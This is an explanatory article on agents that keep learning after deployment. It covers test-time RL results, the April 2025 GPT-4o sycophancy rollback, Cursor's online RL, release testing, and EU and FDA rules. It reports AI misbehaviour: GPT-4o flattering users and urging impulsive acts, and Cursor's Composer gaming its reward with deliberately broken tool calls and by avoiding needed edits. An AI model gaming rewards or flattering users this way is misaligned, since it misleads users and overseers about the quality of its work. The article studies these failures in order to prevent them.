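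The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The models trained on the AIME 2024 questions at test time, but not on the AIME 2026 questions. "Start" is the score after initial training on labelled problems.

| Model | 2024: start | 2024: TTRL | 2024: TEMPO | 2026: start | 2026: TTRL | 2026: TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO3-7B | 33.0 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 22.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.3 | 29.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 13.8 | 24.2 |
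| Qwen3-14B | 42.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 38.1 | 31.7 | 38.8 |

TTRL improved all three models on the questions they trained on but made them worse on new ones. An agent that kept those weights would have done worse on its next tasks, even though its score on the old tasks had risen. TEMPO avoided the decline, but its gains were only 0.7 to 3.4 points on new questions, compared with 16 to 24 on the old ones.

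TTRL also left little variety in the model's answers. After training, Qwen3-8B solved 29.0% of the AIME 2024 questions on an average attempt and only 30.0% in at least one of eight attempts, so for nearly every question its attempts were either all correct or all wrong. The share solved in at least one of eight attempts was 53.0% before test-time training and 61.1% after TEMPO.

The critic needs repeated correction. When Zhang and colleagues froze it after the initial training, the policy improved as before for about 100 steps and then stopped improving. They suggest that the policy had begun to write solutions unlike those the critic had learned to judge. One model that had finished learning from the labelled problems gained almost nothing from another 200 steps of ordinary training on them, but more than 15 points from TEMPO.

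TEMPO has to keep a second model in memory, and with Qwen3-8B, TTRL scored higher than TEMPO on two of the four general reasoning tests. The labelled problems must also resemble the agent's work, because there is no particular reason to expect a critic trained on competition mathematics to judge invoices well. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method on agents or code.

### Practising on related tasks

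An agent that lacks labels for its target tasks can also train on related tasks that have them. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) collected about 265,000 problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning, each with a known answer or a set of tests. Their program selects about 1,000 problems related to the target tasks, using the model's internal representations to balance relevance against variety. The model trains on this "test-time curriculum" with GRPO, using rewards based on the known answers or tests. It never trains on the target tasks, so a wrong majority answer on one of them cannot become a training label.

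With this method, Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 41.7% on AIME 2025 and from 13.7% to 29.3% on CodeElo, a set of programming problems. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems accounted for much of the gain, reaching 38.3% and 22.7%. The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the highest a run reached, averaged over neighbouring checkpoints.

True labels on related tasks are sometimes less useful than votes on the target tasks. For Qwen3-8B, the curriculum averaged 59.2% on three mathematics tests and majority voting averaged 52.6%. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the curriculum averaged 64.8% and voting 69.5%. Hübotter and colleagues think the fixed collection of problems limited what this model could still learn. Voting after the curriculum did better than voting alone, so a developer can use both.

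Hübotter and colleagues also found a flaw in the tests of two programming benchmarks, where hidden test cases had been copied into the prompts as examples. A model could pass by writing a separate rule for each case, without solving the problem. The researchers removed the examples and checked their own training problems for the same leak.

The trained models did best on their target tasks and severely underperformed on unrelated ones. This is acceptable if the developer discards the weights after the job, but an agent that keeps them loses skills it may need later. A suitable collection is also hard to find for work that depends on one company's private procedures.

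### User feedback as a reward

Users know things that no program can check, such as whether a report answers the question they had in mind. But their reactions show whether they liked an answer, not whether it was correct. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

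OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the ratings were one of several changes that had each looked beneficial. The company's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Tests on fixed datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

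The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because, like the new reward, it mostly measured whether people liked the answers. A release test is most useful when it draws on evidence that the training did not use. Some of the people who reviewed this update before its release did notice a problem. An agent that retrains overnight through test-time reinforcement learning normally has no such reviewers, which should worry its developers.

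Some users will also rate dishonestly. In experiments by Hillel and colleagues, a single user could teach a shared model false statements through ratings.

### Training on live traffic at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, trains on what users do with the model's output as well as what they think of it. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a kind of suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

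$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. Each round of releasing a model and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

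In March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests. When Cursor compared users of the old and new versions, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

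Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. The first arose because the training data originally left out examples with broken tool calls. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. Asking then earns more on average whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good, even if the user badly needs the edit. A reward of zero for doing nothing suits Tab, which should often suggest nothing, but it can train an agent to avoid edits it should make. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

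Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than on a simulated benchmark, because people who want working code will object when they don't get it. This seems right for faults that users notice quickly. But code with a security hole can stay in a project for months and look like a success the whole time. Cursor also collects billions of tokens from many users for each update, which a personal agent cannot do.

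### Testing the new weights

A good reward makes a bad update less likely but still possible, so Cursor also tests each version before release. Test results for the original model may not hold for later versions, because an update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. The self-distilled models kept their mathematics scores but stopped refusing harmful requests, which shows that results on one kind of test can be a poor guide to results on another.

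A reasonable release test therefore includes held-out examples of the agent's usual tasks, older tasks it should still be able to do, and requests it should refuse. The developer should decide beforehand which results block a release. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, and they did not block launches. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even when other measurements look good.

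Testing every version takes a lot of computation. Updating every five hours produces up to about 1,750 versions a year. If a million users each had an adapter that changed nightly, testing each new version on 500 prompts would require 500 million responses a day.

Small tests can also miss small declines. Suppose an update makes 6% of tasks newly wrong and 4% newly right, a net loss of two percentage points. On a test of 200 tasks, the updated model still has about a 22% chance of scoring at least as well as the old one. With about 1,000 tasks, the two-point loss would be twice the standard error.

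Small declines can also add up even when every update passes the test. If each update lowers the score by 0.2 points, 50 updates lower it by ten, although no version looks noticeably worse than the one before. The developer should compare each candidate with the original release as well as with the previous version.

### Using the same test repeatedly

A held-out set gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if nobody has used it to choose the model. Suppose 20 candidate updates don't change accuracy on average, but each changes the result on 10% of tasks at random. On 200 tasks, a typical candidate's score will move by about two points, and a developer who releases the best of the 20 will see an apparent gain of about four points that is due entirely to chance.

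The same thing happens over time, because each rejected update leads to another attempt and a harmful one eventually passes by chance. With the 22% chance in the earlier example, about four of every 20 harmful updates would pass. If someone studies the failures and adjusts the training, the process becomes fitted to that test even faster. Tasks similar to those in the test may also enter the training data if users bring them to the agent.

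Developers can slow this by keeping a second set that they use only occasionally and by replacing part of the regular set with recent tasks that a person has checked. They can also require an improvement larger than chance would produce, though this rejects more good updates. Recent tasks also help keep the regular set similar to what a deployed agent's users ask for, which changes over time.

### Limiting the reach of a bad update

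Releasing an update gradually is sensible because tests will miss some faults. A provider can give the new version to a small share of users and compare the outcomes. For an agent with one user, the provider can instead limit what the new version does. It might first propose actions without carrying them out, then handle tasks that the user can easily undo, and only later make payments or send messages. But a gradual release only catches problems that somebody measures, and OpenAI's trial gave the wrong signal even though it reached real users.

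A limit on the KL divergence from the original model can restrict how much behaviour changes. If the divergence over whole responses to a prompt is $D$ nats, the probability of any kind of response can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. With $D = 0.02$, a model that refused a request 99% of the time would still refuse it at least 89% of the time. This bound applies only to the prompt used to measure $D$. A small average divergence on ordinary tasks allows a large change on rare harmful requests, so the measurement should include those too.

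Hübotter and colleagues leave out the KL penalty because their model only needs to do well on its target tasks. That reasoning does not apply to an agent that keeps its weights for later tasks.

Giving each user a separate adapter keeps one user's bad data from affecting others, but each adapter then has less data to learn from and gets less scrutiny unless the provider pays for many tests. A compromise is to keep personal adapters small and short-lived, and to base lasting changes on checked examples from many users.

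### Going back to an earlier version

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and the company changed its system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. This was a favourable case for detecting and reversing a bad update, because there was one shared model, a known good version to restore and a fault that many people noticed.

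If an agent updates every night, its developer also has to save earlier weights and record which tasks went into each update, to be able to return to the last good version and retrain without the bad examples. Saved adapters take up little storage, but the developer still has to test the agent regularly on tasks with known answers to know when to go back.

Restoring the weights does not undo what the agent did with the bad ones. Its payments and messages remain, and any notes it wrote to memory could lead the restored model to repeat the mistake. The developer therefore also has to review the notes and files from the affected period.

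### European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act addresses continued learning in high-risk systems, such as those that judge creditworthiness. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. TTRL creates a feedback loop by design, since the model's answers become its training labels. It is less clear whether an answer that is merely wrong counts as biased.

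Under the EU AI Act, a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. According to Recital 128 in the Act's preamble, automatic changes to a system that continues to learn should not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Article 43 contains the corresponding rule.

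A provider can decide in advance which data an agent will learn from, which weights may change and which tests an update must pass, but it cannot know what the resulting weights will be. The rule covers changes in performance as well as in the system itself, so a plan probably has to state limits on performance too. An update without a gate would have difficulty meeting that condition, because nothing would keep it within the limits.

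These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Many coding assistants and personal agents will fall outside the high-risk category.

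### American rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, but only for medical devices. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective.

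The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance allows changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between devices, so a diagnostic system that adapts separately to each hospital's scanners could qualify. But the changes should be few, specific and testable, which would be hard to achieve for a general agent that learns from whatever its users ask.

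Section 515C also guards against gradual drift. Makers bring many new devices to the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally reviewed.
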